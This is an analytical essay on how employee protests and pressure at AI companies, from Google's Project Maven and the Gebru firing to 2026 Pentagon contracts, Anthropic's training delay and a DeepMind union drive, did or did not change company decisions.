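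Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei gave the details in a paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic had "recently decided" that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. It had therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

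He announced other measures with it:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment.
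- It plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, as Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports.

### Did the doubts cause the delay?

The news story can't have caused the decision to delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson was already describing the delay when Mills was writing. The staff debates behind the story might have, since they could easily have come before the decision, which Amodei called recent. Employees had presumably been debating for some time before two dozen people spoke to a reporter about it, and Hubinger had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But nobody has published the date of the decision or an account of who argued for it.

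Amodei's paragraph on the delay doesn't mention employees. He presents the delay as the company holding itself to a higher standard, but a chief executive would probably write that whether or not his researchers had been demanding a delay for weeks. He had also been calling for a slower pace since his September essay, so he may not have needed persuading.

Some of the measures match the reported doubts better than others. A pause in general releases is close to what employees wanted if they thought the models were unsafe to release. The six-week delay is much less than a halt to training, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The transfer of engineers resembles what Leike asked OpenAI for in 2024. He now works at Anthropic, but no public evidence connects him with the transfer.

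Anthropic had several other reasons to act. ABC News reports that METR had recently reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and now had public investors to reassure. Control of Congress was about to change, and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher. Both companies had worried employees and alarming new models, so comparing them can't show which of the two mattered.

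It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thought this figure slightly too low. He expected more from the 14-day wait, which could push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but employees who own shares did not see them lose value that day.

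The RSP doesn't seem to have forced the delay either. Amodei cited no threshold, and under the 2026 text Anthropic promises to delay only in limited cases. The company has held back before without giving such a rule as the reason. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that it kept its Mythos model back for four months. Karnofsky could fairly cite the November delay as evidence that a company can slow down without having promised to. His critics could reply that nobody outside the company could have predicted the delay, and that Anthropic can end it whenever it decides it has met its own standard. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the new measures over time, which would give employees something to cite again.

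For now, employees may matter most as witnesses. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real delay from the gap Anthropic would have had anyway between finishing one model and starting the next. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. If a sham delay counted as misleading the public about catastrophic risk, SB 53 might protect an employee who told the attorney general, but not one who went to a reporter, as Mills's sources did with their doubts.

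## What happened when staff pressed on present harms and military use?

AI workers campaigned against weapons, censorship and discrimination years before any company had a catastrophic-risk framework, and they won their clearest victory in 2018. The extinction warnings of 2026 can make protests about other issues seem rare.

### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. In April more than 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to pull the company out of the project and adopt a policy of never building technology for war. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the eventual number of signatures at roughly 4,000, and several employees resigned.

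In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published its AI Principles. These ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Still, in October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the new principles.

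Google's withdrawal from Maven meets the tests for staff pressure better than any catastrophic-risk framework does. Google made the decision two months after the staff letter, and it gave up the contract its staff had named. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft, which had faced no comparable revolt over Maven, took over the work. The main reason for caution is that the contract was small, at about $9 million according to press reports, though Google had hoped it would lead to much larger ones.

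That August, journalists revealed Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and employees wrote another open letter. Belfield quotes an email in which two of them complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Politicians and human rights groups had also criticized it, so staff can claim only part of the credit.

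The AI Principles were meant to replace these project-by-project fights with a rule, but the rule on weapons lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing a new version without the bans on weapons and surveillance. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the new standard is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. He objects that a principle should bind a company in advance, and that this one lets Google decide each case as it arises.

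### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. In late 2020 they and other researchers wrote a paper about large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that such models absorb prejudice from the web, use a lot of energy, and write so fluently that readers may believe the models understand what they write.

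Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She replied with conditions, including learning who had reviewed the paper, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they changed nothing.

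Gebru says that Google fired her and that she never resigned. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper for review only a day before its deadline and that it ignored relevant research. He said Google couldn't meet her conditions and respected her decision to leave.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. It asked the company to explain its decision and commit to research integrity. Members of her team wanted Google to offer her a more senior job. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the distrust her departure had caused and promised a review, but he didn't concede that Google was wrong to part with her.

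In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who had reportedly used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data. Her supporters saw the firing as retaliation against someone investigating discrimination. Both sides accept that she had been collecting material, and they mostly disagree about whether the firing was justified.

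On the same day, Dean announced that, following the review, Google would change how it handled sensitive departures, tie senior executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals, and simplify its approval of research papers. Google did not publish the review's findings. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April, and a leading academic conference on fairness in AI suspended Google's sponsorship.

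About two-thirds as many Google employees signed in support of Gebru as had eventually signed against Maven. Their protest led to some internal procedures, but the team they were defending lost both of its leaders.

### Ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta

In March 2023, The Verge reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were under great pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and said it had added people working on responsible AI elsewhere.

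When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November, it moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. It said they would continue to work on preventing harm, which may be true. Someone inside a product group can sometimes fix a problem sooner than an outside critic, but they also report to a manager who wants to ship the product.

These cuts removed employees whose job was to raise objections, in the same year that Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring people to carry out their frameworks. No one has shown that the cuts were punishment for a protest, and Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time. OpenAI later broke up its catastrophic-risk teams in much the same way, which weakens the contrast.

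### Copyright and advertising at OpenAI

Suchir Balaji spent almost four years at OpenAI and helped gather the web data it used for training. He left in August 2024 and in October told the New York Times that the company was breaking copyright law. He argued that OpenAI copies people's work to make a product, ChatGPT, that competes with them, so the fair use exception shouldn't apply. OpenAI answered that it trains on publicly available data and that fair use protects this.

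Balaji's objection was more likely to matter in court than inside the company. The Times was suing OpenAI over the same practice, and in November its lawyers named him as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died that month. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. OpenAI did not change its position on training data in response to his objection.

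Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked on how OpenAI builds and prices its models, resigned in February 2026, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she worried that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs thinking it had no hidden motive, and that a company dependent on advertising would come under pressure to exploit what it knew. She did not call advertising unethical, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

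Hitzig also suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses more to subsidise everyone else, or giving an independent body real control over how the company uses conversations. OpenAI went ahead with the test, having promised that advertisers wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would label the advertisements clearly. She worried about whether those promises would last, so the test's first weeks could not have settled the argument.

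### Sexual content and users in danger

The safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 had opposed its planned "adult mode", which would have let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, she doubted that the company could keep this material away from teenagers or reliably block content that exploited children. OpenAI says her firing had nothing to do with her objections. Steven Adler, who had once led product safety at OpenAI and had since warned about the race to AGI, argued in the New York Times in October 2025 that before allowing erotica, OpenAI should publish evidence that it had dealt with some users' mental health problems.

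In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the adult mode indefinitely. Employees had raised concerns, but so had investors, and the company was dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products. Staff pressure was probably one of several causes.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations in which a Canadian user described gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged the company's leaders to warn the police, the Wall Street Journal reported. The leaders decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk, OpenAI's threshold for contacting the authorities, so the company only banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

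After the newspaper revealed the internal debate, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. The employees had asked for a judgement about one person rather than a new policy, and there are good privacy reasons not to report everyone who writes about violence. OpenAI changed the policy eight months later, only after a mass killing and the government's anger.

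### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use" of its models by removing two limits from its contract. The limits barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. If Anthropic refused, the government would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic's leaders refused, so this time the employees who needed to press their managers worked for its competitors.

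Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together and keep refusing the same two uses. The organisers said they were unaffiliated with any AI company, political party or advocacy group, and they verified that signatories were current employees. The letter accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that another would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's plan to counter this and "create shared understanding and solidarity" by showing where people at each company stood.

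The letter had over 450 signatures within a couple of days, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Almost 400 came from Google, and about half of all signatories stayed anonymous. By 10 March there were nearly 900 signatures. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees also backed Anthropic in a court brief, including Dean, by then Google's chief scientist.

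On Friday 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That day, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* gave this as an example of how little one company's refusal achieves when another will agree instead.

### What OpenAI agreed to

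OpenAI published part of the contract. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines, the two that Anthropic had drawn and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so on paper this limit largely repeated the government's existing rules.

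OpenAI relied more on how it would supply the models: it would run them in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve security-cleared OpenAI engineers. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the agreement didn't allow. It also said that the contract referred to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in 2026, so later changes in the law wouldn't loosen the contract's limits.

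The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had to take the protections on trust, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance misleading at best. One problem is that US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, so a contract that allows every lawful use may allow what most people would call mass surveillance.

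On 2 March OpenAI added wording to its Pentagon deal that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, a ban that covers personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that Altman announced the change to employees in a memo, which he then posted publicly. He apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

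The new wording is the most staff got from a military dispute in 2026. It came within three days of the deal, which suggests their pressure played a part, but over the same days customers were boycotting ChatGPT and lawyers were criticizing the published clauses in detail. The new wording also addressed only one of the letter's two concerns, leaving the clause on weapons unchanged. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

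### Google signs too

Two months later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". As the news leaked, about 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai, and more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. Their demand was broader than the February letter's. They asked Google to refuse all classified work because it could not otherwise be sure how the military was using its models. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who said the number of signatories later reached about 1,000.

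Google told staff it "proudly" works with the military. Under its contract with the Pentagon, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that got in the way of a lawful use. OpenAI's published terms don't include that requirement.

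The same kind of letter had worked in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, said it no longer did because layoffs had weakened staff and managers thought AI might replace some engineers. She also said Google had made organising harder after Maven by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The protest was also smaller, while Google's parent company had grown from roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 to nearly 200,000 now, so the share who signed fell from about 4.7% to 0.5%.

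Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected petitions to fail. His essay describes a different plan, which assumed that Google would hardly notice 100 ordinary engineers leaving but would be badly hurt by losing a few stars. He concentrated on Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean and brought him a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. He also sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff, but Turner never heard their verdict.

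He thinks the campaign delayed the deal. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after a staff revolt eight years earlier, and that the court brief had added to their doubts. Senior managers had assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign, and he resigned when it did. Dean had also left by August, though nothing public connects his departure with the contract. Turner is describing people who disappointed him, and he doesn't disclose his conversation with Dean, so others may have done more in private than he knew.

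He does credit Google with one refusal, when it stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review. This suggests that some internal limits outlasted the 2018 pledge. But he worries that the review process can't catch much under the new deal, because the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google what it uses Gemini for.

### A union at Google DeepMind

Staff in London have since tried to regain some of their lost bargaining power. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Only union members voted, and recognition would cover about 1,000 people (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). If recognized, the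 union would be the first at a leading AI company.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Staff left the meetings feeling ignored. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google would have to respect the result. It says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

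Union recognition might still not get staff what they want, because Google described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, and it could negotiate all of those without discussing a weapons contract. But a union would give employees an organisation that management can't close the way it closed the mailing lists.

Some staff left instead of waiting. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit over what AI might do one day. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving for similar reasons.

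### How often did pressure work?

The table also includes Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against the contract at two offices. Google said the people it fired had disrupted work, but some of them denied taking part.

| Case | What staff wanted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, Google, 2018 | No work on warfare | Let the contract lapse; published AI Principles, but dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
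| Dragonfly, Google, 2018 | No censored search engine | Ended the project |
| Gebru and Mitchell, Google, 2020–21 | An explanation; research integrity | Parted with both; changed internal procedures |
| Nimbus, Google, 2024 | An end to the contract | Fired about 50 people; kept the contract |
| Balaji, OpenAI, 2024 | No training on copyrighted work without permission | Nothing |
| Police warning, OpenAI, 2025 | A report to the Canadian police | Refused; changed its rule after the killings |
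| Adult mode, OpenAI, 2025–26 | No launch without better protection | Fired one critic, denying a link; shelved the mode |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | A different way to pay for ChatGPT | Nothing |
| Pentagon agreement, OpenAI, 2026 | Refusal of two military uses | Signed; tightened the surveillance terms |
| Pentagon agreement, Google, 2026 | No classified work | Signed |

Companies dropped a project in three of the ten cases and adopted a new rule or contract term in three. Someone lost their job in three, and nothing changed in three. Maven and the adult mode each count twice. The count of job losses assumes that Gebru's account of her departure is right and sets aside OpenAI's denial about the adult mode. These numbers can't show how often staff succeed in general, because they cover only disputes that reached the press and miss those settled quietly, such as when a product manager drops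 a feature because an engineer objected.

Employees did best when they opposed a particular project that the company could cancel. Rules were harder to win, and Google has since dropped the most important one, its weapons pledge. Petitions also did little to protect colleagues. For example, Gebru didn't get her job back despite a petition with nearly 2,700 signatures.

Military use makes up four of the ten cases, and it doesn't fit neatly under either present harms or catastrophic risk. Surveillance with purchased data is already possible and, experts say, legal. The concern about autonomous weapons is partly about later models. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, and that he was more concerned about the precedent the contract set for better ones. The protesters' concerns also spanned both categories. Turner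 came to the issue from alignment research, while Liguori objected to wars already under way and also thought racing to deploy AI agents was a terrible idea.

Employees who object to military use can cite little in the catastrophic-risk frameworks, which are meant to guard against theft, criminal misuse and loss of control, not lawful use by a military customer. They have to rely on a usage policy or a contract instead, and in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing for contracts with as few limits as possible.

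## Why did staff pressure concentrate on extreme risk rather than bias or liability?

Staff at AI companies have protested about many things. Google's largest staff protest, in November 2018, was about sexual harassment. Belfield records that 20,000 employees and contractors joined the one-day walkout, which helped to end the company's requirement that full-time staff take complaints to arbitration rather than court. The focus on extreme risk has been clearest at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2023, where most employees who publicly criticised their company or industry did so over catastrophic risk. Balaji, who objected to copyright infringement, and Hitzig, who objected to advertising, were exceptions.

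Employees' concerns can differ from their demands, and both can differ from what the company grants. An engineer may worry about a biased hiring tool but demand nothing, because she can fix it herself or expects her manager to refuse. A company may also grant something that nobody demanded. So a theory that correctly explains why researchers fear extinction may still not explain why their employers wrote catastrophic-risk frameworks.

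### What researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses to a survey they ran in June and July 2024 of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. Only 3% named existential risk, while 4% named alignment and control, 4.5% named bias and 4% named privacy.

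Researchers' answers about AI risk depend on how the question is asked. When the same researchers could tick harms on a list, 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime, Tech Brew (2025) reported. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,013 American experts about particular problems between August and October 2024. It found that 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, and 70% about people getting inaccurate information from it.

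Extinction looks like a much more common worry when researchers are asked how probable it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to AI Impacts' regular surveys of machine-learning researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. These numbers also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. The typical answer of 10% that Nolan cites from 2022 was for extinction or something similar caused by losing control of AI. The typical answer for such an outcome from AI in general was 5%, although it should be at least as high because it includes the loss-of-control cases. Margaret Mitchell complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

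A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about criminals using it this year. So surveys of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is and surveys of what worries them most may both be roughly right.

Dangers of the kind the frameworks cover rank nearer the top in the newest survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 which three of 24 risks concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Opinion may have moved since 2024, but we can't tell by comparing the two surveys, because they used different questions and recruited different people.

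None of these surveys isolates staff at the leading AI companies, and 77% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the surveys give only a rough baseline. If company staff had the same main worries as researchers in general, and were equally likely to act on each, bias should have led to a good share of the public protests at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has led to almost none. Either staff there worry about different things, or something stops them from turning worries about bias into public demands.

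### Why many worries never become demands

Most software developers who regret their work seem to keep quiet about it. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, analysed by researchers in Oslo. Over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would ignore the problem if their job put them in a compromising position.

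In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to such worries. Between May and August 2022, they collected 115 survey responses from software engineers and interviewed 21 of them. The engineers decided what counted as an ethical concern. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Three people mentioned inequality, and the researchers don't list extinction among the concerns. The respondents volunteered because they had a concern, so the counts don't show how common each concern is among engineers.

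Widder and colleagues found that the more a concern called the organisation's purpose into question, the harder it was for engineers to get anything changed. Bugs were the easiest. When one engineer reported an error in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and fixed it. Features were harder to change because a manager had asked for them, and whole products were harder still. The hardest concerns to resolve were about why the company existed. An engineer at a payday lender felt there was no point in raising his, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

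Bias in an AI product is often a problem with one feature, which a team can fix by retraining the model or adding a test. Nobody has to write an open letter, so there is no public record of staff pressure. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs who used generative AI at work. About 30% reported testing for fairness or bias, compared with 14% who reported adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Presumably few of them worked at a leading AI company, but many firms evidently test for bias routinely.

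Copyright and advertising are harder subjects for staff to press, because they concern what an AI company builds its models from and how it makes money. Staff could press extreme risk without asking the company to close, because a catastrophic-risk framework turns it into smaller requests, such as a test before release or a filter on answers about weapons. Otherwise it would probably be the hardest subject of all, since the most radical demand is to stop building the technology.

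### Selection: the companies hired people who already worried

Staff may have focused on extinction because they already considered it the most important risk before they applied. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the community that many of these staff came from. It grew out of the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future). Ahmed and colleagues argue that members sustain the community through career advice, web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they bring the community's priorities into wider debates.

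Philanthropists have paid for much of this. Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded as Open Philanthropy, has a team that brings talented people into work on global catastrophes. Asya, a member of the team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that it gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team asked 329 people, including employees of AI companies, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Unprompted, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, and 20% named the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

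Asya also gives individual histories, such as that of Gabe, a student who received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, when he started at Harvard. He joined a weekly dinner discussion on the subject, attended workshops, became director of the student AI safety group and eventually joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in doing so left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

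If the selection explanation is right, staff at companies that recruit heavily from this community should protest more about extinction, and people who arrived by other routes should protest about other things. The evidence fits fairly well. Anthropic, whose founders came from the same community, had the largest share of staff signing the July 2026 letter. Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI over advertising, and Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's hardware work, left over the Pentagon agreement. There are counterexamples, such as Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over military contracts.

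The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a funder was assessing its own grants and surveyed people who already worked on global catastrophes or seemed likely to. Some of them were also worried about these risks before any programme reached them. One of Asya's examples, Max, had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well. The community gave people like him colleagues and jobs, but they already believed AI was important.

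Selection also can't explain why Hinton and Bengio became worried late in long academic careers. It best explains why staff were concerned, and it may help explain why they made demands, because like-minded colleagues find it easier to organise. It doesn't explain why a company would agree to those demands.

### Scarcity: alignment researchers were harder to replace

Companies may have listened to alignment researchers because they needed them. Researchers who worried about losing control of AI had helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and few others could do their work. Companies could more easily do without ethics specialists who reviewed other people's products. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team while rushing to release new models, apparently with little fear of the consequences.

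The engineers in Widder's study described their own power in similar terms. One said that management might pause a project if it looked like losing a large group of employees, but that the effect of one person's ultimatum depended on his leverage. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to object, while immigrants on work visas risked having to leave the country if they lost their jobs. A well-paid alignment researcher whose skills are scarce enough to attract offers from several companies has less to fear than most of these engineers did.

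But scarce skills should give staff leverage on any issue. Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind is close to a direct test of this, because Turner was an alignment researcher who campaigned about military use rather than extinction, and lost. Some of the biggest successes came from staff whose skills were not especially scarce. The thousands of people who signed the Maven letter or joined the walkout included many ordinary engineers, whose leverage came from their numbers.

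OpenAI's Superalignment team had scarce skills too, but it still didn't get the computing power it was promised. Scarcity probably helped safety staff get heard and gave them some protection from retaliation, but it doesn't explain why companies conceded on one subject rather than another.

### Acceptability: leaders agreed, and the cost lay in the future

Company leaders could more easily grant demands they already agreed with, and Hassabis, Amodei and Altman had all talked publicly about catastrophic risk before their companies published frameworks. The first frameworks also had little effect on existing products. Google DeepMind said its framework covered dangers beyond the abilities of current models, so it could adopt the policy without withdrawing anything from sale. By contrast, accepting Balaji's objection to training on copyrighted work would have immediately threatened ChatGPT.

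Evidence from ordinary companies supports the claim that leaders' priorities matter. Smith and colleagues found that product managers who reported a commitment from leadership had between 1.94 and 4.42 times the odds of adopting each of eight responsible practices, including bias testing and audits. This is a correlation in self-reported data, but it agrees with their interviews, in which managers said that promotions went to people who shipped products and that nobody could safely slow down unless leaders asked for it. If leaders do have this influence, bias gets attention where they care about it, and the heads of the AI companies cared more about extinction.

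Employees also learn to ask for what they can get. A machine-learning researcher in Widder's study worried that a project to identify people from their faces would enable surveillance. He left out most of his ethical argument and told his managers that the team was too small to do it, and they switched to an easier task, checking whether two pictures showed the same person. Researchers at AI companies may have done something similar by presenting extreme risk as a problem of testing and engineering, which their employers are good at. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better.

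Only this explanation predicts that companies will promise most when the danger is distant and retreat when keeping the promise would become expensive. The timing of Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment fits this prediction, though Karnofsky gave other reasons for the retreat.

The strongest objection is that companies have since made real sacrifices. Anthropic's filters against weapons questions annoyed customers, OpenAI held back Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026. But the delays were short, and leaders who believed in the danger chose them. Meta's framework is harder to explain, because its chief AI scientist didn't believe in the danger, but Meta probably wrote it because of the promise it made at Seoul.

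How acceptable a demand was to a company's leaders explains concessions better than anything else here. But this explanation weakens the case that staff pressure produced them, because the more the leaders already agreed, the less their staff had to do with the result.

### Other routes: bias and injury have courts and regulators

Someone turned down for a job because of a biased hiring tool can sue, and a newspaper can sue over the use of its articles, but no court can compensate anyone for an extinction that hasn't happened. An employee who worries about discrimination may reasonably leave the matter to a regulator or a campaign group, while one who worries about losing control of AI may feel that nobody will act if the people inside the companies don't.

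Liability is an unlikely cause for staff protest, since few people resign because their employer might lose a lawsuit. Employees usually mention legal risk to persuade a manager who doesn't share their ethical concern, and then the company's lawyers take over. A written warning that a product breaks the law could become evidence against the company, so the lawyers have good reason to control who writes what.

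In February 2021, Reuters reported on an internal email from Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, about a paper he had co-written showing that language models can leak their training data. Carlini complained that company lawyers had made the authors change "dangers" to "risks" and delete a finding about leaked copyrighted text. Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. A warning that future AI might escape human control is much less useful to a lawyer suing the company than a finding of that kind.

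If this view is right, companies can be expected to change their conduct on present harms after lawsuits, scandals or new laws, but rarely after staff letters. The cases of OpenAI's rule on contacting the police and Balaji's objection to copying fit this pattern.

Google employees protested over Timnit Gebru's departure in 2020, even though discrimination law was decades old. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have since given staff worried about extreme risk legal routes too. If staff pressed their employers only when they had no other recourse, pressure over extinction should have eased in 2026, but it grew. This counts against that explanation without refuting it, because the laws are new and staff may not trust them yet.

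The effect of legal restraints is harder to assess. If lawyers keep complaints about liability off the record, outsiders will see few of them even if staff make many. The lack of public demands about liability is therefore poor evidence that employees don't raise it in private.

### Learning: critics of bias left, and others took note

Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, within three months, and Microsoft and Meta later broke up teams that did related work. People who cared about bias could conclude that it was hard to criticise a large AI company while working there. Gebru founded an independent research institute, and Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that makes models and data openly available.

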